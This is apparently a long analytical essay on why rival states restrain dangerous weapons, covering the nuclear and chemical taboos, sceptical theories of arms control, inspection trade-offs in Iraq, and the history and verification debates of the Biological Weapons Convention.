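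A state might also hold back out of concern for precedent. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers the term "tradition" and argues that leaders uphold it partly because breaking it would harm their reputation and might encourage others to follow. Schelling similarly wrote in 1960 that both superpowers would probably avoid nuclear weapons in a limited war, even though both officially denied that such a war could stay non-nuclear. These explanations rely less on moral conviction than Tannenwald's does. They also imply that restraint would weaken faster after a first use, because much of its value lies in the unbroken record.

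Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asked why people came to regard gas as especially shameful when they accepted other weapons that kill just as cruelly. He argued that nothing about the weapon made this inevitable. The stigma arose partly because governments at the Hague conference of 1899 renounced shells designed to spread poisonous gas before any army had them ready for battle, so gas was already forbidden when the First World War began. The ban did not prevent its use in that war, but later campaigners could appeal to it.

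In the Second World War Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Price argued that fear of retaliation cannot by itself explain this, because both countries also feared having their cities bombed, yet they bombed each other's cities anyway. His argument is good but not conclusive, because gas was awkward to use and slowed the armies that used it, while many commanders believed that bombing could win the war. Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s showed that the taboo against it did not restrain every government.

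Survey experiments have raised doubts about how firm the nuclear taboo is. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's suspected nuclear laboratory. Most preferred conventional weapons when these would work as well as nuclear ones, but support for a nuclear strike rose steeply when it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. In Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), respondents read about a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 Americans, and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city might force a surrender instead. A majority approved of the nuclear attack even though it would kill 100,000 civilians, and approval was only slightly lower when the number was two million.

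These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about governments, because respondents spent a few minutes on an invented story and had no allies, generals or historical reputation to worry about. Leaders might be more inhibited than the public, but voters probably could not be relied on to stop a leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons.

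A norm helps more if officials would feel disgraced by even a secret breach than if they fear only condemnation. Such disgrace lowers *T*, and once *T* is no higher than *R*, restraint holds however long a breach could stay hidden. Condemnation comes only after discovery, so it lowers *P* instead. In the basic case, reducing *P* from 1 to 0 extends the tolerable lag from six rounds to eight. A norm could therefore replace monitoring only if governments have absorbed it and do not merely respect it in public.

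### Restraint that nobody negotiated

Some evidence for this view comes from outside arms control. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much further analysis. Some would fail any strict test of restraint. For example, according to his Verfassungsblog essay, investors in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

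Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that societies routinely slow down valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her most relevant case for rivals is the cloning and genetic modification of humans. She thinks these could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them and, as far as she knows, have no explicit agreement not to. A man who edited babies' genes in China was imprisoned there.

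Grace argues that people in different countries can make the same choice for similar reasons, or because breaking a custom brings disgrace, without anyone resisting a constant temptation to cheat. That seems plausible for cloning, but the temptation may also be small. A genetically enhanced child would take about twenty years to grow up, and with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a benefit twenty rounds away counts for only about 12% of its value.

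AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of the benefits people gave up: geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, could be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers could have saved 100,000 to a million lives from COVID-19. It lists only those two and nuclear power as investigated cases. It lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as plausible cases that nobody on the project has yet examined. The best-documented examples therefore show that large benefits do not always overcome opposition, but they reveal less about military competition.

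The main objection to such collections is that many of the technologies were too expensive or did not work well. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel raised it against Maas's claim that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. He thought weak batteries were a far more likely cause, and noted that the energy density of batteries had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

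The objection is probably right for electric cars. The general reply is that cost and performance partly result from earlier choices, since a technology people dislike attracts less money and improves more slowly. Maas also accepts in Verfassungsblog that some governments gave up projects because the projects seemed unworkable or redundant, but insists that real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was the reason in a few cases, which is far fewer than 160.

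A technology that endangers its owner also performs poorly, and this kind of poor performance may make restraint among rivals easiest. After listing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, Grace adds that "maybe these just aren't useful". She illustrates the point about AI with a game in which a state loses 1 unit by building and takes 10 from its rival if it builds alone. If building is safe, both states build. If building is certain to destroy everyone, a loss of 10 for each state, neither wants to build whatever the other does. With a 50% chance of destruction, each does best to copy the other, as in the assurance game.

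With her payoffs, a state gains by building alone only if it thinks the chance of destruction is below 45%, but it prefers to join a rival that is already building as long as that chance is below 90%. The two states may disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 60%, the confident state builds whatever its rival does, and the worried one then does better to build too.

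## The view that the successes prove little

A state that expects a weapon to ruin its owner will probably leave it alone with or without a treaty. Sceptics suspect that most celebrated agreements were nearly this easy. Some think rivals can agree only on things that no longer matter, or that governments promise only what they already meant to do. Another argument is that demanding agreements are rare because the inspections they need can put a state in danger.

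### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray held that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", and called this the arms control paradox. Payne (2020) sets out the reasoning in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. States arm because of their political quarrels, and the same quarrels stop them from agreeing on limits worth having. Once the quarrels end, they can agree easily, but the agreement matters much less. Gray drew his evidence from the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the American-Soviet talks of the Cold War.

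David Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, applies the paradox to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He observes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France. It might want them with Russia and China, but he thinks neither will accept meaningful limits, because both are building up their forces to displace the United States as the leading power. He favours talking to them, but not negotiating.

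His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. American officials hoped that Moscow would then see less need for offensive missiles. According to Trachtenberg, the largest Soviet build-up of weapons for striking American forces came after the treaty. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, makes the same complaint about a century of arms control, arguing that the United States honours even the "spirit" of agreements while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Payne, Trachtenberg and Dodge all write for the National Institute for Public Policy, which Payne co-founded, so their views do not independently confirm one another.

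Gray's claim is hard to test because a defender can explain away any successful treaty by saying that relations were already good or that the limits were trivial. Gray dismissed another scholar's theory of peace as a "tautology" that restated the problem, and his own paradox is open to the same charge. To avoid this, anyone testing the claim has to judge how hostile the parties were, and how much they wanted the weapon, without looking at whether the treaty succeeded.

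On that test, the ABM Treaty is a difficult case for the sceptics. President Nixon signed it in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of Haiphong harbour, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies for North Vietnam, so the two powers were plainly still rivals. Trachtenberg also thinks the treaty left Americans without defences they should have had. If so, it mattered. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers a better explanation. States sign treaties to pursue disarmament, stability or advantage, and one treaty can serve all three aims. Rivals therefore don't need to share a goal, as long as each expects to do better with the treaty than without it.

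Gray's defenders could answer that even the Cold War agreements depended on improved relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that pursuing restraint can itself help improve relations. The two effects are hard to separate because the same leaders usually pursue both restraint and better relations. Gray's paradox is plausible as a tendency, but it probably doesn't hold in every case.

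### Depth and the selection problem

By the 1990s, a group of legal scholars and political scientists had found that governments generally comply with treaties, even though other governments rarely punish those that don't. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the finding but doubted what it implied.

They imagined a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that kept its budget. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Treaties present a similar selection problem. Governments choose which ones to join, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they avoid promises they would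 be tempted to break.

On this view, a treaty should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and his colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, has been adding 50 a year, and accepts a limit of 1,200 for ten years. The limit requires no cut from its current force, but it is a fifth below the 1,500 missiles the country would have if the trend continued. If the country's planners had already decided to stop at 1,200, the true depth is zero. Budgets and internal plans are therefore better evidence than either estimate.

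Measured this way, several well-known agreements look shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze launchers for land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The 1979 agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The START agreement cut warheads by about 40%, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it as a deep agreement between rivals, since the Soviet system that had built those weapons no longer existed. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

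They argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two countries have tariffs of 100% and weight the next round at 95% of the present one. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

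None of this requires a world enforcer. Downs and colleagues suspect that decentralized punishment often works best. They argue mainly against people who think that goodwill, technical help and openness are enough.

The argument also applies better to the prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance game. In an assurance game, a deep treaty, one that greatly changes both states' behaviour, could still leave them little temptation to cheat. Such a treaty would need little punishment, so weak enforcement does not prove that a treaty was shallow.

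Shallow agreements can deepen. Under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorized sanctions only once. When members agreed in the 1990s to lower trade barriers further, they also made rulings binding unless every member rejected them. This fits the prediction that deeper agreements come with stronger enforcement, although trading partners are not necessarily military rivals.

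Oil tanker regulation is a better example of cooperation deepening without a central enforcer. For more than two decades after 1954, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978, governments began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily see. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Almost all tankers came to comply, even though the tanks were expensive. Regulating something visible made the rules much easier to enforce. However, a port can detain a tanker far more easily than one great power can punish another.

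### When monitoring is dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive, so two states should usually be able to agree on the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to the transparency-security trade-off that appeared in the Baruch negotiations.

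In their model, one state might arm and its rival might respond with an attack or a build-up of its own. An attempt to arm costs *k* in each round and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. It detects a successful attempt at once. As before, δ is the weight given to the next round. The rival makes concessions while the state complies and withdraws them if it discovers cheating.

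Let *S* be what the two states together save by avoiding conflict, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward. Let *G* be how much better the state would do with the new weapon than after being caught without it. The state complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, discounted by one round. The right side is the expected gain from an attempt to arm, minus its cost. The lowest τ that satisfies this condition is the amount of transparency the agreement needs.

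To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose everything in dispute is worth 10. A war now would give the rival 6 and the state 2, and destroy the remaining 2. With the new weapon, the state would get 8 from a war. So *S* is 2 and *G* is 6. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and *k* is 0.1, the rival needs at least a 43% chance of detecting an attempt in each round. If its satellites and spies give it that chance, the two can make a deal without inspections.

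Now suppose they provide only a 10% chance. The state has to admit inspectors, who may also find weaknesses in its defences and so raise what the rival can expect from a war. The deal also has to leave the state well enough off that it would not rather expel the inspectors and arm openly. With these numbers, the rival will keep the deal only while it expects no more than about 6.9 from a war. The table shows what happens if any military advantage the rival gains is an equal loss to the state.

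| Rival's gain in a war from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the state can safely allow | Possible deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% | Barely |
| 0.3 | 63% | 40% | No |

In the last row, inspections good enough to reassure the rival would also tempt it to attack, and safer, more limited inspections would miss too much cheating. Each row requires more detection than the one before because inspections weaken the inspected state, which makes the forbidden weapon more valuable to it.

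The model implies that states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however hostile the states or tempting the weapon. That contradicts Gray's view that hostility itself makes agreement impossible. But a hostile rival is more likely to exploit what its inspectors learn, so hostile states could still fail to agree, as Gray noticed, for a different reason.

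The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or dual use, or happens near other secrets. Inspectors can watch a few large plants that make nuclear material without seeing much else. But to make sure nobody is turning the material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases.

The period between the world wars fits this fairly well. Governments limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could see them in the yards. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because countries could quickly call up reservists and switch civilian aircraft factories to military production. Britain refused those inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

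Cold War talks about freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes their cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused all that spending.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new commission, UNSCOM, inspected Iraq alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Arms Control Association explains that Iraq had to prove its compliance. The Council linked the end of sanctions to disarmament and could use force if Iraq refused. A later resolution added long-term monitoring and checks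 on imports.

Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war. For years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors discovered these only after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected following a family quarrel. That was in 1995, so detection took about four years, even though the inspections were far more intrusive than most states would accept.

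Although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, it continued to obstruct inspectors. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), a favourite tactic was to delay them for an hour or two while officials cleared a site. Saddam expected nothing worse in response than continued sanctions and very limited strikes.

Saddam had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved sites tied to his security. In recordings captured after the invasion, officials discuss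 whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Many Americans took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Before the war, the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* described seven years of "tricks and obfuscations" meant to protect weapons programmes. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but they did not expect to find much because Iraq was skilled at concealment. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Saddam believed that Washington must already know the truth.

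The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A successor body began inspections in November 2002. Its inspectors left in March 2003, and the invasion began on 19 March (Agnew, 2007, *Iraqi Weapons Inspections*). The occupying forces searched the country and found no stockpiles or active programmes.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington were too dangerous for Saddam. They reject the common theory that he encouraged doubts about his weapons to deter Iran, and say no evidence supports it. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, focuses instead on how hard it is for a former cheat to decide how much to reveal. Honest new declarations would have proved that Iraq's earlier ones were false. This problem arises even where inspections reveal no military secrets.

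Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that without the trade-off there would have been no war. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (January 2003) noted that President Bush and Congress strongly supported removing Saddam, while no other Security Council member had this as its official policy. A government that wanted him gone might have rejected whatever the inspectors reported. The case also departs from the model because in 2003 the United States saw cheating that wasn't there. In the model, a rival may miss cheating but never makes this mistake.

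Still, MERIP was right to argue that inspections had worked, judged by whether they contained Iraq's weapons, though they had not convinced Washington. Because a victorious coalition imposed the inspections on one side, Iraq is closer to an unpromising experiment with central enforcement than to an example of rivals restraining each other. Keiger (2006) compares it with the disarmament of Germany after the First World War. In both cases the victors quarrelled, the inspectors lacked independent intelligence, and the inspection system lasted barely seven years.

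### Can inspectors learn less?

Better technology can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realized that they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. Negotiators chose narrower inspections for the treaty signed in 1987. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Technology was only part of the solution, because Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than valuable secrets.

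A missile is large and has a recognizable shape, and the inspectors knew which factory to watch. A sensor like this would help less against a small laboratory in an unknown place. A neutral inspectorate could also reduce what rivals learn about each other, but only if neither side can infiltrate it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspectorate in Iraq. Satellites can replace visits, but only for activities visible from above.

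### What would count for and against the sceptics

A single clear exception would refute Gray's paradox as he stated it, but not the argument of Downs and his colleagues, who allow for exceptions. A treaty that states kept without being able to check one another would challenge Coe and Vaynman's argument, but only if at least one party was tempted to cheat.

| Sceptical argument | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
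|---|---|---|
| Gray: rivals cannot agree on anything important | Agreement comes only after the quarrel has eased, or covers weapons nobody wanted | States in a serious dispute give up something their armed forces had asked for, and keep to it |
| Downs and colleagues: high compliance may reflect undemanding treaties | Plans from before the treaty already met its limits, and deeper cuts came only with stronger penalties | A treaty reverses a programme that was under way, or its limits tighten for decades while penalties stay weak |
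| Coe and Vaynman: monitoring can be too dangerous to accept | Talks fail where the forbidden activity is close to military secrets, and succeed where outsiders can watch it | Tempted states keep to limits that nobody can check, or refuse inspections that would reveal nothing else |

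## Biological weapons: does a ban hold when nobody can check it?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, so its history shows what happens when each party has to trust the others to comply. Biological weapons spread disease-causing microbes, or toxins (poisons that living things make), to harm people, animals or crops. Three years before the treaty, the United States gave up its biological weapons without asking any rival to do the same.

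### What the United States gave up

The American programme began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s the army's plant in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make weapons from anthrax, tularemia (a bacterial infection that disables and sometimes kills) and other diseases. The army had also tested some of them outdoors. In 1965, near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, aircraft sprayed live tularemia bacteria upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. Such trials suggested that a small amount of agent could infect people over a very large area.

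Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of the programme in spring 1969. A year earlier, thousands of sheep had died near an army test range in Utah, apparently from drifting nerve gas, and the public had grown suspicious of the army's work in this field. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, collected the views of the armed forces, diplomats and White House science advisers. On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970.

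Jonathan Tucker, who reconstructed Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), found several motives. Officials doubted that the weapons had much military value. Infected soldiers can fight for days before they fall ill, sunlight kills many microbes, and a change of wind can carry the rest to the wrong place. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States could also rely on nuclear weapons instead. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

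The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made another argument to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Nuclear weapons cost so much that few countries could threaten American cities with them. If American researchers proved that germs could kill as many people for far less money, poorer countries would learn how to do it too. Countries that already had nuclear weapons, like the United States, therefore had the most to lose from a cheap alternative.

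The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, argued for keeping an offensive biological capability, and the army had spent more than twenty-five years building one. In that sense the United States gave up something it wanted, which was real restraint. But the civilian agencies did not back the Chiefs, and biological weapons were the ones Nixon valued least. He kept the large American stock of chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first.

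The American nuclear arsenal does not fully explain why the United States gave up biological weapons. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and faced the same problems with wind and sunlight, yet it went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The two governments reached opposite conclusions about the worth of much the same weapon.

Nixon's decision did not depend on what Moscow did. In terms of the two games described earlier, Washington acted as though complying was better for it whether or not Moscow complied. That made American restraint very stable. It also left the United States without the threat to resume that Schelling's theory relies on, because nobody would have believed that it would rebuild a weapon it considered useless.

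Even a government that had volunteered to disarm could not make its own agencies comply perfectly. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency disclosed that one of its scientists had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin, against Nixon's order. The amount was tiny, but it had stayed hidden for five years.

### A treaty that judges purposes

Britain, which had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. Until then diplomats had discussed them alongside chemical weapons, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until March 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

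The first article of the Biological Weapons Convention defines what is banned by its purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile ends. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. It applies to organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, and it allows doctors to grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

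The ban is hard to check because a breach depends on intention. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine one month and for a bomb the next. Quantity is a clue, since no vaccine trial needs tonnes of anthrax, but outsiders have to get into the building to measure it.

The convention gives its parties no right to inspect one another. A party that suspects another may consult it, or complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may then investigate. The parties promise to cooperate, but the Council's permanent members could veto any investigation of themselves. American officials accepted these terms partly because they had already decided to disarm and thought they were conceding nothing.

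No party used the complaint route until 2022, when Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its accusation that the United States and Ukraine were developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council rejected the request in November, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The UN had said in March that it had no information about a violation. *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*, a news agency report in Tiroler Tageszeitung, noted that Russia had offered no proof and that no sign of such laboratories had appeared.

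The accusation has persisted since the vote. Kommersant reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then leaving her post as US director of national intelligence, published material about some forty American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Studying pathogens is legal, and every country with a public health service does it. But without inspectors whom both sides accept, nobody can authoritatively clear an innocent laboratory.

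### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was a founding party and one of the three governments that keep the convention's official documents. It had studied germ weapons since the 1920s. In 1973, a year after signing, its leaders approved a large new programme that would use the young science of genetic engineering, and they set up an organization called Biopreparat to run much of it. Biopreparat's cover as a civilian enterprise was partly true, since it also made vaccines and other medical products. The defence ministry also kept its own laboratories.

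Most of what outsiders know about the programme's size comes from people who worked in it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and the whole Soviet programme about twice as many. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, designed to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came. He also described stocks of the virus that causes smallpox, a disease health workers had just eradicated. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas checked such accounts against documents and other interviews. They confirmed that the programme was enormous but doubted some of Alibek's technical claims.

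The first strong hint that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban came from an accident in April 1979, when people in the city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a release from a military laboratory in the city, and in March 1980 they raised the matter publicly. They never took it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry.

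The Soviet meat story could have been true, because anthrax infects livestock and people can catch it from carcasses. Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, found it plausible for much of the 1980s. He could test it properly only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed victims' families and worked out where each patient had spent the daytime hours in the first days of April. They published the results as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

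Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, up to fifty kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, just before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would have scattered cases wherever people bought it. Tissue that two local pathologists had kept from autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson and his colleagues counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

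The study proved that the laboratory had leaked anthrax. It could not by itself prove a breach of the convention, because the amount was so small that a defensive laboratory might have held it. Clearer evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organization. Alibek, who had held a higher position, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed the account.

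Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's information privately with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to endanger their other dealings with him. In January 1991 he let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but a staff member at a Siberian laboratory told the British inspector David Kelly that it was working with smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to offensive work. In a declaration that year, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme from 1946 to 1992.

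In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another. British and American experts visited civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russians visited pharmaceutical plants in the other two countries. The process then stalled because Russia would not open its military laboratories without reciprocal access, which the other two would not grant on its terms. By the mid-1990s it had lapsed. Foreign inspectors have never entered the main Russian military sites, and later Russian officials have retracted much of Yeltsin's admission.

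### Sixteen years

How long the Soviet breach went undetected depends on when one dates its start and what counts as detection. The Biological Weapons Convention did not fully bind the Soviet Union until it took effect in 1975, though Biopreparat began earlier.

| Start of the breach | Public American suspicion, March 1980 | Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | Yeltsin's public admission, May 1992 |
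|---|---|---|---|
| New programme, 1973 | About 7 years | About 16 years | About 19 years |
| Convention takes effect, March 1975 | 5 years | Over 14 years | 17 years |

Sixteen years is probably the fairest figure, because Pasechnik gave other governments their first detailed inside account of an organized programme. Under the condition for restraint derived earlier, a ban can deter little when a breach goes undetected for that long. With a round of one year and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, δ^16 is about 0.19. If mutual compliance is worth 3 a year and mutual racing 1, complying is the better choice only when an undetected breach is worth less than about 3.45 a year, so a government would have to be nearly indifferent to the weapon to comply.

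This calculation makes the convention look stronger than it is, because it assumes that a state caught cheating will be hurt by the arms race that follows. The United States and Britain did not restart their own programmes when they learned of Biopreparat. Their restraint survived this serious breach, which suggests that it had never depended on Soviet compliance.

In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia, where refugees had reported a poisonous "yellow rain". Meselson and others later identified much of the supposed evidence as the droppings of wild bees. The United States has not withdrawn the charge, but most outside scientists who examined the samples came to doubt it. The United States probably made this false accusation in the same few years that it missed most of a real programme.

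### Why Moscow did not believe Washington

Nixon had expected other countries to follow his example, or at least to stop fearing American biological weapons. But many Soviet officials seem to have concluded that the renunciation was a trick. They knew how good the American programme had been and found it hard to imagine a superpower giving it up. The Soviet Union hid its own military industry behind civilian names, so they could easily suppose that American drug companies were also a cover for weapons work.

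American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme, apparently to make the Soviet Union waste money. It is hard to know how much these reports influenced Moscow, which had other reasons to go ahead. Leading Soviet biologists, for example, wanted funds for genetics, and the army was the most likely source.

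How much the disbelief mattered depends on what the Soviet leaders wanted. If they would have complied had they trusted the United States, better evidence of American disarmament might have prevented Biopreparat. If they wanted the weapon anyway, proof that the United States had none would have made cheating more attractive, because they would have had a monopoly.

One late episode gives some support to both readings. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites. He later said he had expected to find a hidden programme, but changed his mind after seeing disused or converted buildings at Pine Bluff and elsewhere. But his superiors wanted a report that the Americans still had a programme. The inspection persuaded an honest sceptic whom Nixon's announcement twenty-two years earlier had not, but it could not persuade officials who needed an American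 threat to justify their own work.

### The inspectors who never came

In 1995, after the Soviet admissions, governments began negotiating a protocol for checking compliance with the convention. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, a small international staff would have visited some of them at random, and any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach.

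The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The transparency-security trade-off applied here too, to commercial secrets as well as military ones. European allies supported the draft and thought imperfect checks were better than none. In December the Americans called for ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks stopped.

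Mahley had a serious point about detection. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that could make a biological weapon, two of them are doing so, and inspectors raise the alarm at 80% of guilty sites and, by mistake, at 5% of innocent ones. If they visit every site, they can expect 1.6 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 3% of alarms are real. If they go back to each suspicious site and make errors at the same rates, about a third of the second alarms are real. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because an innocent vaccine plant that looked odd on the first visit is likely to look odd on the second.

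In a secret project called Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had arranged for people to buy ordinary commercial equipment and build a small germ factory in Nevada. The factory produced a harmless relative of anthrax and attracted no attention. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001. The experiment supports Mahley's claim that visits to declared sites would miss a small hidden one. It also illustrates what the protocol's supporters feared, because a foreign inspector who found such a factory would have had only American assurances that it was defensive.

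Governments did not return to verification for two decades. In December 2022, they agreed to set up a group of experts to consider, among other things, what a system of checks could look like, Tiroler Tageszeitung reported. The group missed its first target, and its seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), part of British analyst Richard Guthrie's series on the talks. The members added a session in February 2026 to keep up momentum.

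By the end of the ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). That figure overstates their progress, because it measures the amount of text, including passages agreed only informally, and no country has to stand by any of it if the whole document fails. Every member has a veto because the group decides by consensus. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned whether checks should be legally binding and resisted language that would allow funding from bodies that are not parties, such as the European Union.

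An older dispute is about trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some countries want easier access to equipment and materials for peaceful research, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons. Both claims have a basis in the convention, which promises scientific exchange but also forbids assisting a weapons programme.

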